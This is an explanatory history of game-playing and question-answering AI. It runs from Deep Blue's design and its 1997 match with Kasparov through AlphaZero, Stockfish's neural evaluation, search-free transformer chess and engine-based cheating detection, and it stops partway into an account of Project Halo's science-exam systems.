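*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the 1997 machine, an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 custom chess chips, for a total of 480. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so in principle the system could search about a billion. In searches lasting more than a minute against Kasparov, it averaged 126 million. The familiar figure of 200 million applies to quiet positions. The speed probably fell short because it is hard to keep so many chips busy. Alpha-beta also skips fewer positions when a processor has to start on one move before another move's score arrives.

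A three-minute search covered over 20 billion positions, compared with the 44 that the chess master in de Groot's experiment had looked at. Such searches reached a full-width depth of 12.2 plies on average.

Deep Blue also searched some lines much further than others. Deep Thought had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, an international master, who clearly saw more deeply than the machine. Campbell and colleagues concluded that no uniform search, however fast, would reach as far as strong players can along important lines. They gave up about two plies of full-width depth to search selected lines more deeply. Unlike a type B program, Deep Blue searched every move to a minimum depth, which the team called "insurance", and then searched further where the play was forcing.

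A forcing move is one that leaves the opponent only one good reply, or very few. If White gives check and Black has a single reasonable answer, those two plies add little information, so the program can search two plies further to compensate. But doing this every time makes the search grow without end. Deep Blue therefore gave each such pair of moves partial credit, perhaps 1.75 plies for a very forcing pair and less for a weaker one, and extended the line only once enough credit had built up. An isolated check did not extend the search, but a long series of checks and threats could take it far beyond its normal depth. The program tracked credit separately for White and Black, and when one side used credit for an extension, the other had to give up the same amount.

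The chips also held the evaluation function. A fast part added up the values of the pieces, adjusted for the squares they stood on, in one tick of the chip's clock. When that estimate was not good enough, a slower part scanned the board one column at a time for features such as exposed kings, trapped pieces and pawns with a clear path to promotion. In an ordinary program, every new feature slows the evaluation, so the program cannot search as deeply. On Deep Blue's chips, the evaluation took the same time however much weight each feature had, so the designers could include a great many. The 1996 version had about 6,400 features and the 1997 version over 8,000, compared with the handful in Shannon's formula.

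The team had to decide how much weight to give each of these features. Gerald Tesauro, an IBM researcher whose neural network had learned to play backgammon at a world-class level, helped tune the weights. Once the chips were made, the team could change the weights but could not add features, and the paper calls the resulting set of features an "embarrassment of riches". The team added many of the new features in response to particular mistakes in the 1996 match or in practice games against the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Benjamin had beaten a small version of Deep Blue 2–0 before the 1996 match, which did much to persuade the team to hire him.

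Benjamin and other grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand. Outside the book, Deep Blue could use a summary of 700,000 recorded games to give a bonus to moves that strong players had chosen often and successfully. It also had endgame tables with the exact result of every position with five or fewer pieces, and of some with six. These tables, many of them Thompson's, had been computed in advance by other programs.

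### One move, from position to choice

Deep Blue's most famous decision was its 37th move in the second game of the 1997 match. It was playing White and had a strong position. Kasparov had just captured a pawn.

A member of the IBM team, sitting opposite Kasparov, typed the capture into a terminal. The position was no longer in the opening book and had too many pieces for the endgame tables, so Deep Blue had to search. One processor, the master, explored the first few plies and sent the resulting positions to the other processors. They searched a few plies more and passed their own positions to the chips, which handled the last few. Each chip generated captures first, beginning with low-value pieces taking high-value ones. It followed exchanges until the position was quiet, then computed a score and returned it. The processors combined the scores by minimax. Deep Blue repeated the process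 one ply deeper each time, using the previous pass to guess which moves to try first.

The early passes of the search favored a queen move, Qb6, which won material. Its score then fell because, according to Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the deeper search had found that Kasparov would get good play for the material he lost. The machine spent roughly 15 minutes on the move, compared with its usual three or so, and changed its preferred line repeatedly before choosing a bishop move, Be4. The bishop blocked a black pawn that had Kasparov's own bishop stuck behind it. Advancing that pawn had been his one hope of counterplay.

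A grandmaster would say that White had given up quick gains to keep control. Deep Blue simply scored Be4 higher than Qb6, with no such description of its plan. But speed alone would not have produced that choice. The program's evaluation function also had to weigh material against position, and Schaeffer and Plaat, who both worked on game-playing programs, marveled at how well it did so.

### The matches of 1996 and 1997

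Deep Blue first played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996, using 216 chips to search 50 to 100 million positions a second. It won the first game, the first time a reigning world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov then studied its weaknesses, evened the score at 2–2 and won the last two games, for a final score of 4–2. The Independent reported that Deep Blue's programmers turned down a draw in the fifth game, which it went on to lose.

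The team decided that the machine searched well enough and spent most of the next year on its evaluation function. They also more than doubled the number of chips, and the average speed rose to between 1.25 and 2.5 times its earlier level. By a common rule of thumb, doubling a program's speed added about 100 rating points, so this increase would be worth about 30 to 130 points, and probably less at the depths the machine searched. Schaeffer and Plaat thought the biggest advance was in the evaluation.

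The rematch took place in New York from May 3 to 11, 1997:

| Game | White | Result | Score (Deep Blue–Kasparov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kasparov | Kasparov won | 0–1 |
| 2 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 1–1 |
| 3 | Kasparov | Draw | 1½–1½ |
| 4 | Deep Blue | Draw | 2–2 |
| 5 | Kasparov | Draw | 2½–2½ |
| 6 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | 3½–2½ |

Near the end of the first game, in a losing position, Deep Blue played a terrible rook move. Campbell told UALR Public Radio (2014) that a bug had made it choose the move at random. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind it. There is little evidence for the popular story that the bug unsettled Kasparov for the rest of the match. Kasparov wrote soon afterward that his strategy had worked perfectly in game 1, but that game 2 "left a scar".

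Kasparov had expected the machine to capture material in game 2, as other programs did. When it declined, he saw "a very human sense of danger". He resigned eight moves after Be4. By the next day, people analyzing the game on the internet had found that he could have drawn it by perpetual check, an endless series of checks. Kasparov said it was the first time he had resigned a drawn position.

After game 3, Kasparov suggested that a person might have been choosing Deep Blue's moves. He questioned how a machine could find Be4 and then allow such an easy draw. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that the consequences of Be4 were within the machine's search depth, while the perpetual check that would have drawn the game was slightly beyond it. Kasparov had also missed the draw, so it may not have been easy to find.

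Kasparov demanded printouts of the machine's analysis, and IBM refused to provide them during the match. The AI researcher Drew McDermott, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, thought this reasonable, since the printouts would have given Kasparov the same kind of advantage his opponent would have gained by bugging the hotel room where he discussed strategy. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) reports that IBM gave him printouts the day after the match ended. Later that month, he complained that they were incomplete. Benjamin has since written that IBM gave Kasparov copies in 1997 and eventually put the logs on its website. The logs list the lines Deep Blue considered but not why it preferred one, so they were unlikely to satisfy someone who wanted to know its reasons.

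As another check, Silver (2015), in *Deep Blue's cheating move*, gave the position one move before Be4 to the leading chess programs of the day. All of them chose the pawn capture that Deep Blue had played, though the queen move that Kasparov expected would also have kept a large advantage if White followed it with Be4. A machine could therefore find such moves without human help. This doesn't establish what happened in 1997 in the locked room where the computer stood, but nobody has produced any real evidence of interference.

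Kasparov's complaint about how the match was organized was better founded. IBM was his opponent, the sponsor and the host, and it paid the officials. Schaeffer and Plaat accept the point but don't doubt the officials' integrity, and they note that the same arrangement had not bothered Kasparov when he won in 1996.

The last game decided the match and lasted only 19 moves. On his seventh, Kasparov pushed a pawn to h6 when he should first have developed a bishop. Deep Blue sacrificed a knight to expose his king, and he never recovered. Opening books already covered this error. The Independent called it a known trap and suggested that Kasparov had forgotten the order of the moves.

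### How much six games can establish

Deep Blue scored 3½ out of 6. If it and Kasparov were exactly equal and drew half their games, each game would work like two coin tosses, with half a point for each head, and the match like 12 tosses. Deep Blue would need at least seven heads to win the match, which happens about 39% of the time. Even if Kasparov were 100 rating points stronger, the machine would have about a one in ten chance of winning under the same model.

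By Heinz's formula, it would take about 135 games to be 95% confident that a player scoring 58% was the stronger one. Frequent draws reduce this number because they make results less variable. Kasparov played the full-size machines of 1996 and 1997 a total of 12 times and won 6½–5½ overall.

Schaeffer and Plaat believed Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances, including at least one missed win in game 4. He also chose openings he rarely used, to confuse the computer. Deep Blue had faced only one of the world's best players, and they thought Anatoly Karpov, with his quieter style, might have given it trouble.

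The match showed that a machine could beat the world champion under tournament conditions, which was the milestone people had named. No one knows whether Deep Blue was the best player in the world in May 1997. Kasparov asked for a ten-game rematch with an independent organizer. IBM declined and took the machine apart because, according to Benjamin, the company had nothing to gain from playing again.

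### What people had already done for the machine

A beginner has to learn what a chessboard is, how the pieces move and what counts as winning, and then slowly work out what makes a position good. Deep Blue started with all of this in place:

| Part of the problem | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| Rules | Circuits that generate only legal chess moves |
| Representation | A board of 64 squares in silicon, and an operator to type in moves |
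| Goal | A numerical score to maximize |
| Features | Over 8,000 patterns that might matter, with weights |
| Openings | A hand-made book and a summary of past games |
| Where to look further | Rules for giving credit to forcing moves |
| Match decisions | When to resign or accept a draw |

The machine itself contributed a great deal by working out, from all this, what to play in positions that nobody had seen before. Its builders could not have chosen the moves themselves, because Campbell had been a good amateur and even Benjamin was far below Kasparov's level. Schaeffer and Plaat thought few people would have guessed from game 2 which side was the computer.

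Deep Blue's builders learned from the defeat of 1996 by looking at the lost games, deciding what had gone wrong and designing new features to fix it. Deep Blue itself could not have noticed that its chips lacked a pattern it needed to recognize, and it could not explain a move to Benjamin in words.

In 1989 Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people. Deep Blue could do none of these things. It could not even play checkers, which uses the same board, because its chips could generate only chess moves.

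## 1997 to 2026: what the win was taken to show, and what later engines added

Less than a month after Kasparov's defeat, John McCarthy repeated in the journal *Science* his complaint that chess programmers had neglected science. In *AI as Sport* (1997), he wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. There would have been some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He called Deep Blue's win the culmination of 22 years of engineering, but the machine had used many millions of times as much computing as a human player does. McCarthy took that difference as a measure of how little researchers understood about intelligence.

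McCarthy named three habits of human players that programmers had dropped or never managed to copy. People ignore most legal moves. They also apply conclusions from one position to another. An early Soviet program did this by rejecting a move if a similar one had failed in a parallel position, but the programs of 1997 rejected the same moves millions of times each. Finally, people divide the board into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, study each part somewhat separately, and then consider how the parts interact. McCarthy thought that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as usual, but programs would be unable to search deeply.

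He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computing, perhaps one second per move on a single model of computer, so that programmers would have to look for better methods. Deep Blue was a fine machine, but programmers had abandoned some of the methods that seemed most likely to be useful elsewhere. This undermines Shannon's hope that work on chess would help solve more important problems.

### Whether Deep Blue was thinking

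Hofstadter gave up his 1979 forecast before Deep Blue had won a match. In February 1996, after Kasparov beat it in Philadelphia, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He said Kasparov was still a deep thinker, but a machine could bypass deep thinking "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". The Spokesman-Review ran the article under the title *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*.

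"Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" Hofstadter asked in a 2013 profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He said it revealed nothing about how people play or how Kasparov sees a chessboard. That is largely true, but a result that is useless to psychologists can still teach people something about the task. Hofstadter had learned from chess computers that chess didn't require what he thought it did.

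In 2014 Douglas Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers that his forecast had been "dead wrong". In a 2023 interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed Kasparov's defeat as the first of several supposedly unreachable goals that "started toppling", followed by Go, translation and poetry. He had first concluded from the defeat that chess was more mechanical than he had thought, but as more goals fell, he came to doubt his sense of what was hard for machines. He described the experience as traumatic.

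The linguist Noam Chomsky compared a computer beating a grandmaster to a bulldozer winning an Olympic weightlifting contest. The comparison is a good reason not to feel humiliated. But a bulldozer does lift the weight, so the comparison doesn't help much to decide whether Deep Blue really thought.

In a 1999 essay for The New York Review of Books, the Berkeley philosopher John Searle argued that Deep Blue did not understand chess. He imagined a man who knows no chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass him symbols that represent chess positions, though he doesn't know this. He looks up what to do and passes other symbols back. If the book is good enough, he wins games without understanding anything about chess. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so it doesn't understand chess either. He thought Deep Blue was about as relevant to human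 psychology as a pocket calculator.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book Searle had reviewed, replied in The New York Review of Books that the man is only one component and that the whole system understands, just as Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons do. Searle answered that if the man cannot get from the symbols to their meaning, neither can the whole computer.

Searle's argument has little to do with chess. It would apply equally to a program that wrote novels and ran a hospital, since that program would also be manipulating symbols. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore not count any performance by a computer, including the 1997 win, as evidence of understanding.

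Searle also called chess mathematically trivial because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue could not find the best move by searching every possible continuation. Unlike a calculator, which follows a procedure that gives the right answer to a sum, it had to choose a move from fallible estimates before its time ran out.

In the same 1996 newspaper article, Herbert Simon said that a computer thinks to some degree when it is selective about where to look for an answer. He admitted that he had not expected brute force to contribute so much, but concluded, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking". Simon was not a neutral judge, since he had been predicting a computer champion since 1957.

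Drew McDermott took a middle position in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*. He considered Deep Blue unintelligent because it was so narrow. It could win a game but could not recognize a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game afterward. But he rejected the popular argument that it had no intelligence because it searched "blindly". He argued that any explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as no single neuron is intelligent. If a grandmaster's skill came from unconsciously comparing a position with 10,000 remembered ones, people would call it insight, but they would call the same comparisons mechanical in a computer because they could watch it work through the list.

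In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov described a pawn sacrifice by Deep Blue in 1996 that made him feel he was facing a new kind of intelligence. He changed his opinion when he later found out that the machine had calculated every line as far as winning the pawn back six moves later.

McDermott called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent. He compared people who deny that it thinks about chess to someone who denies that airplanes fly because their wings stay still. Hofstadter had used the same image to reach the opposite conclusion. For him, flying stood for playing good chess and flapping for thinking, so the machine played well without thinking, whereas for McDermott, flying stood for thinking and flapping for the human way of thinking.

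### Chess without general intelligence

These arguments mix up two claims. The first is that championship chess does not require general intelligence. Deep Blue proved this by winning, because a single counterexample refutes the premise that anything that plays at that level must be generally intelligent. Davis, writing before the 1997 match, illustrated the machine's narrowness by pointing out that it could not answer whether a bishop that starts on a black square can ever reach a white one. A child who had just learned the rules could work out that it can't, because bishops move diagonally.

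The other claim is that Deep Blue had no intelligence at all. This does not follow from the first, since a system can lack most human abilities and still have part of one. No chess result could have settled it, because Searle, Simon and McDermott broadly agreed about what the machine did and disagreed about whether "thinking" requires consciousness, selective search or some breadth of ability.

Davis still thought Hofstadter had been right about something deeper. Kasparov won in 1996, Davis argued, by stepping back from the game and working out where Deep Blue was weak, which the machine could not do to him. A year later, this was not enough for Kasparov to win. Davis had allowed for that, and held that a reasoner with this ability would still be far more adaptable than one without it. Adaptability is a good reason to value general intelligence, but winning at chess had turned out not to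 require it.

### From Deep Blue to a phone

Human champions fell behind computers gradually. In 2002 the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5½–½. Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz by 4–2 in 2006, and serious matches between champions and computers on equal terms mostly ended. Kasparov wrote in a 2018 editorial that a smartphone app could be stronger than Deep Blue.

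For about two decades after 1997, the best programs kept the same basic design, with alpha-beta search and an evaluation function whose features came from people. But they became much more selective. In null-move pruning, for example, a program checks what happens if the side to move passes. If that side still does so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the program stops analyzing it. Programs also searched unpromising moves less deeply. These methods partly restored the selectivity whose loss McCarthy regretted, though they relied on rules that programmers wrote and tested for chess.

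### How AlphaZero learned

When reporters asked about Deep Blue in 1996, the forecaster Paul Saffo wondered what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go. Programmers had never found good rules for evaluating Go positions. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built programs that learned on their own to evaluate positions, and then applied the method to chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the result, AlphaZero.

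AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a position s and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is the expected result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The search uses p to decide which moves to examine, and v replaces the hand-built evaluation function.

The network guides a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The search consists of many simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program averages the new value into the record of every move along the line. At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest total of

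Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has tried all the moves together, and c is a constant. (This is slightly simplified.) Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 16 visits, with these invented figures:

| Move | P | n | Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 |
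| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.24 = 0.54 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 + 0.20 = 0.00 |

The network initially favored A, but B has done better, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well, the search will spend most of its time on B. If not, B's average will fall and the search will turn to other moves. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move its search has visited most.

Averaging suits a neural network better than minimax does, because the network's evaluation of an unfamiliar position can be badly wrong. Minimax takes the highest or lowest value at every level, so one large error can determine the choice of move, whereas errors tend to cancel out in an average over many positions.

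DeepMind started with random settings in the network, so AlphaZero's first games against itself were close to random. During training, it ran 800 simulations before each move. After each game, the program had two things to learn from: the result z, which was −1, 0 or +1, and the share of visits π that the search had given to each move. Training adjusted the network to reduce the error

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

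The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is large when its move probabilities differ from the search's. The third, where c is another constant, discourages extreme values of θ, the network's adjustable settings.

Suppose the network gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search then visited them 200, 560 and 40 times. The training targets are each move's share of the visits, or 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, so training raises the probability the network gives B in similar positions. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, learning to imitate it improves the network, and the next search starts from better probabilities.

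DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips to generate games for AlphaZero and 64 more to train the network. The chess version overtook the engine Stockfish after four hours, and training ended after nine. In those nine hours, it played 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

### The matches against Stockfish

DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for chess, for Go, and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. Each copy then played 100 games at one minute per move against a leading program:

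| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Silver and colleagues called AlphaZero's smaller search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach", of the kind Shannon had proposed. AlphaZero still examined nearly five million positions a minute, far more than any person could.

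Stockfish's supporters objected to the conditions. Stockfish ran 64 parallel searches but had only one gigabyte of memory to store positions it had already examined, so it kept losing earlier work. It had no opening book. Its developers had programmed it to save time for difficult positions, but the match gave it a fixed minute per move. Stockfish 8 was also a year old, and the two programs ran on such different hardware that nobody could say what an equal contest would be.

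DeepMind answered most of these objections in a longer paper in *Science* in December 2018. This time the programs played 1,000 games, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory and endgame tables. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with an opening book.

The critics had a point about the size of the gap. AlphaZero's 64% score in the first match corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, but its 57.45% score in the second corresponds to only about 52. Still, luck cannot plausibly explain the lead in the second match, because the standard error over its 1,000 games is about 0.6 percentage points. Luck could have explained Deep Blue's win, which was decided over six games.

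### In what sense AlphaZero was more general

*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. Its generality lay in the learning method:

| | Deep Blue | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Circuits for chess moves | Supplied by people for each game |
| Board and moves | Fixed in the chips | Laid out by people as grids for each game |
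| Features of a position | Over 8,000, chosen by people | Learned |
| Openings | Hand-made book and past games | Learned |
| Where to look further | Rules about forcing moves | Learned move probabilities |
| Another game | Impossible without new chips | Possible after training a new network |

DeepMind used almost the same settings for AlphaZero in all three games. It adjusted only the amount of random noise that made the program try unusual moves, based on each game's typical number of legal moves. The team also set a maximum game length. AlphaZero rediscovered the 12 most popular human chess openings without training on any human games.

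DeepMind also built AlphaZero without a step for dividing the board into parts, which McCarthy had called "absolutely necessary for Go". The network may have learned to do something similar in training.

Once trained, each copy of AlphaZero was as narrow as Deep Blue. The method also depends on conditions that most tasks do not meet, and a doctor or a bookkeeper has none of them. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of its world, could practice millions of times at no risk, and received an indisputable result at the end of each game.

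### Stockfish adopts a neural network

In 2020 Stockfish recovered by adopting an idea from shogi programs. The Japanese programmer Yu Nasu had designed a neural network for them in 2018 that was small enough to work with a fast alpha-beta search. It is called an efficiently updatable neural network because the program does not recompute everything after each move.

The first layer of the network adds up a list of numbers w for every piece on its square. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, only two entries change:

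new sum = old sum − w(knight on g1) + w(knight on f3)

The rest of the network is small, so Stockfish can still evaluate millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Stockfish's developers trained the network on evaluations by an earlier version of the engine, which used human chess heuristics. Human knowledge therefore still reached the program indirectly.

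AlphaZero's success raised doubts about whether alpha-beta was the best way to search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, follows AlphaZero's design and is extremely strong. But in 2024 Ruoss and colleagues still described Stockfish 16, which uses alpha-beta, as the strongest engine. The lasting change was in evaluation, where learned networks have largely replaced hand-built rules. Engines still use both alpha-beta and AlphaZero's kind of search.

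By the mid-2020s, enthusiasts' lists rated the best engines at around 3600, while Magnus Carlsen's highest FIDE rating was 2882. These ratings come from separate pools, so the gap of about 700 points isn't a reliable measure of how much stronger the engines are. Ruoss and colleagues measured Stockfish 16 at just 2940 against other programs on Lichess, a chess website, at a second and a half per move. Stockfish would still easily beat any human player.

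### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also tested how well a network could play without searching. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 270 million adjustable settings to predict the estimates. To play, the program gives the network the position and each legal move in turn, then chooses the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

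The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which the paper describes as grandmaster level. Memorization alone cannot explain this, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The network also solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33% of which began from a position it had trained on. AlphaZero, using search, solved 95.6%.

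Against other programs, the same network was rated only 2299, so "grandmaster level" applies only to its games against people. By the Elo formula, a player with its rating against people should score 97% against a player rated 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations for the gap: people resign lost positions, whereas programs play on; the two groups' ratings are hard to compare; and programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably.

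The network often could not rank several winning moves, because its predictions put them all in the top category, so it sometimes made aimless moves instead of finishing the game. When it gave each of its five best moves at least a 99% chance of winning, the program played the one Stockfish ranked highest. It therefore did use a searching engine, but only to finish games it had practically won.

Search still adds a great deal. In a tournament among the programs, AlphaZero's value network alone was rated 1992, while the full program, using 400 simulations per move, was rated 2470. The transformer's skill also depended on search, because it came from Stockfish, which had searched in advance.

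The experiment nevertheless weakens the argument that playing chess well at a glance, as masters often do, takes a general ability to perceive patterns. After 1997, someone could still make that argument while conceding that brute force wins at chess. Hofstadter had expected programs to need something like this ability when he made his forecast. The transformer plays at a glance better than nearly everyone but can do nothing except evaluate chess moves, so it did not need general intelligence to learn whatever patterns it recognizes.

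### What changed for people

Engines changed how people prepare. A player can now find out within seconds where a game went wrong, which once required a strong coach, and professionals use engines to work out openings far in advance. In 2010 Kasparov observed in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, that "humans today are starting to play more like computers". He hoped that people and machines would work as partners and play better than either could alone. For some years such teams beat engines, but as the engines improved, the human partner had less and less to add.

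Cheating became much easier because a player needs only a phone and a few seconds out of sight. At the 2006 world championship match, Veselin Topalov's manager complained about how often Kramnik went to the bathroom, though nobody produced evidence that he had cheated. *Chess and Informatics*, by the computer scientist and international master Kenneth Regan, places these accusations in the history of computer chess. Regan has developed statistical tests that compare a player's moves with an engine's.

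In a simplified version, suppose players of a certain strength choose the engine's top move 55% of the time. Over 200 moves, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A player who matches the engine 72% of the time is nearly five standard errors above the expected rate, which is very hard to attribute to luck. But someone who consults an engine only once or twice in a game will barely change their match rate, even though those may be the moves that matter most.

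The best-known dispute began in September 2022, when Carlsen withdrew from a tournament after losing to the 19-year-old American grandmaster Hans Niemann. Niemann admitted to cheating online when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person. Chess.com then reported that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games but found no concrete evidence that he had cheated in person.

Kurzweil had predicted that once computers won, people would decide that chess had never been important. Searle saw no reason why they should, and he was right about this. Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, after the COVID-19 pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* had drawn in many new players. Engines probably helped spectators by showing who was ahead, but there is little evidence that they caused the boom.

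Other fields gained less from Deep Blue than some people had expected. In August 1997, *Communications of the ACM* said in its introduction to articles by Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997) that its AI contributors expected Deep Blue to lead to powerful applications. Deep Blue's chips were useless for anything but chess. The most important later ideas came into chess from other games, AlphaZero's method from Go and Stockfish's network from shogi.

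In 2022 DeepMind extended AlphaZero's method beyond board games, using a version called AlphaTensor to look for faster ways of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. For 4-by-4 matrices in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, it found a procedure with 47 multiplications, two fewer than the best previously known. The researchers first had to turn the problem into a single-player game with legal moves and a score.

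## 2002 to 2019: hand-built knowledge systems and test-specific solvers take science exams

A science exam is hard to turn into a game with legal moves because the questions are in English, can cover anything in a textbook, and sometimes depend on facts the textbook omits because every student knows them. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft with Bill Gates, began paying researchers in 2002 to build machines that could answer AP science questions. This was twenty years before Gates set AP Biology as a challenge for OpenAI.

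Allen wanted a "Digital Aristotle", a program that would hold much of the world's scientific knowledge, answer new questions about it and explain its answers. It would tutor students and help scientists with fields outside their own. His company Vulcan called the work Project Halo. AP exams suited the project because they had a syllabus, an established marking scheme and years of student results.

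### The Halo pilot

The project began in October 2002 with a six-month pilot, according to Semantic MediaWiki's *Project Halo*. Vulcan hired three teams. The research institute SRI International led one, with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin. The others came from the German company Ontoprise and the American company Cycorp, which had spent years writing down common-sense knowledge for computers.

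Each team received 50 sample questions and the same 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook, and had four months to prepare. Vulcan chose these pages partly because a machine could handle them without understanding diagrams or reasoning about uncertainty. The need for diagrams made physics a less suitable subject.

All three teams built knowledge-based systems. People write facts and rules in a logical language to form the knowledge base, and a program called an inference engine combines them to reach conclusions nobody entered. For example, SRI's system contained the fact that sodium hydroxide is a strong base and the rule that strong acids and bases are strong electrolytes, which break up completely into ions in water. From these it could work out that a solution with one mole of sodium hydroxide per liter has one mole per liter each of sodium ions and hydroxide ions.

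After the four months, Vulcan installed the systems on its own computers and released an exam the teams had never seen. It had 50 multiple-choice questions and 50 written ones, which divided into 168 parts for marking. Three chemistry professors gave each part one mark for correctness and another for the explanation, so a system could not get full marks by guessing the right letter.

However, none of the systems could read the questions, so the teams had two weeks to translate them into logic by hand. A committee checked that the translations had not added or removed anything that would help a student.

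Most of the professors marked the systems above 40% for correctness. On the multiple-choice questions, SRI and Ontoprise got about 70% and Cycorp a little over 50%. All three did considerably worse on explanations. The Seattle Times' *Vulcan project aims to build 'Digital Aristotle'* (2004) reported an AP score of 3 out of 5, compared with an average of 2.8 for students. But that score assumed that SRI's system would do as well on the rest of the syllabus as it had on its 70 pages, while students had to know the whole course.

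Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than the others because it included so much general knowledge. The extra knowledge gave it no measurable advantage. Some of its explanations ran to more than 16 pages, and the important chemistry was hard to find among the trivial steps.

### Why the pilot systems failed

When the systems failed, it was mainly because the engineers who wrote the rules did not know enough chemistry. SRI's system did best. SRI had recruited four chemists, who condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page list of terms and laws before the engineers encoded anything. The other teams said they would use chemists if they could start again.

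The work also cost each team roughly $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for the 70 pages. At that rate, a 1,000-page textbook would cost $10 million.

Some questions defeated all three systems for a different reason. One asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and then asked whether the result was acceptable. The usual shortcut for the concentration of hydrogen ions is

[H⁺] = √(Ka × C)

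where Ka measures the strength of the acid and C is its concentration. With the exam's figures, this gives √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵), or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a pH of 7.4. Pure water has a pH of 7, and adding an acid cannot make it alkaline. A good student would notice this and realize that the shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that come from the water itself. Including them gives

[H⁺] = √(Ka × C + 10⁻¹⁴)

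and a pH of about 6.97.

To answer the whole question, a system would have had to examine its own method and recognize why it had gone wrong. UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, an account by one of the teams, calls this inability to reason about reasoning one of the systems' most intriguing shortcomings. The missing ability resembles the ability to step outside a system, which Hofstadter had expected a chess champion to need. As with chess, a machine could evidently pass in chemistry without it, at least on these topics.

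The systems also failed to explain the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula. The first counts oxygen atoms in a molecule, and the second counts molecules. The systems contained the necessary knowledge but had no method for comparing the two.

### AURA and a worked biology question

In 2004 Vulcan began a second phase, in which scientists were to enter the knowledge themselves. *Enabling Experts to Build Knowledge Bases from Science Textbooks* (Chaudhri, John and colleagues, 2007) describes the near-term goal as encoding 50 textbook pages each in physics, chemistry and biology. SRI, the University of Texas and Boeing built the resulting system, AURA.

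*Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes two kinds of AURA user. A scientist with a graduate degree entered knowledge from the textbook after 20 hours of training. Someone else, who needed only a high-school education in the subject, asked the questions after four hours of training.

One of their examples is about a cell seen through an electron microscope. It has a cell wall, a nucleus and a large central vacuole (a fluid-filled compartment). The question is whether the cell is probably eukaryotic, a plant cell, prokaryotic or bacterial.

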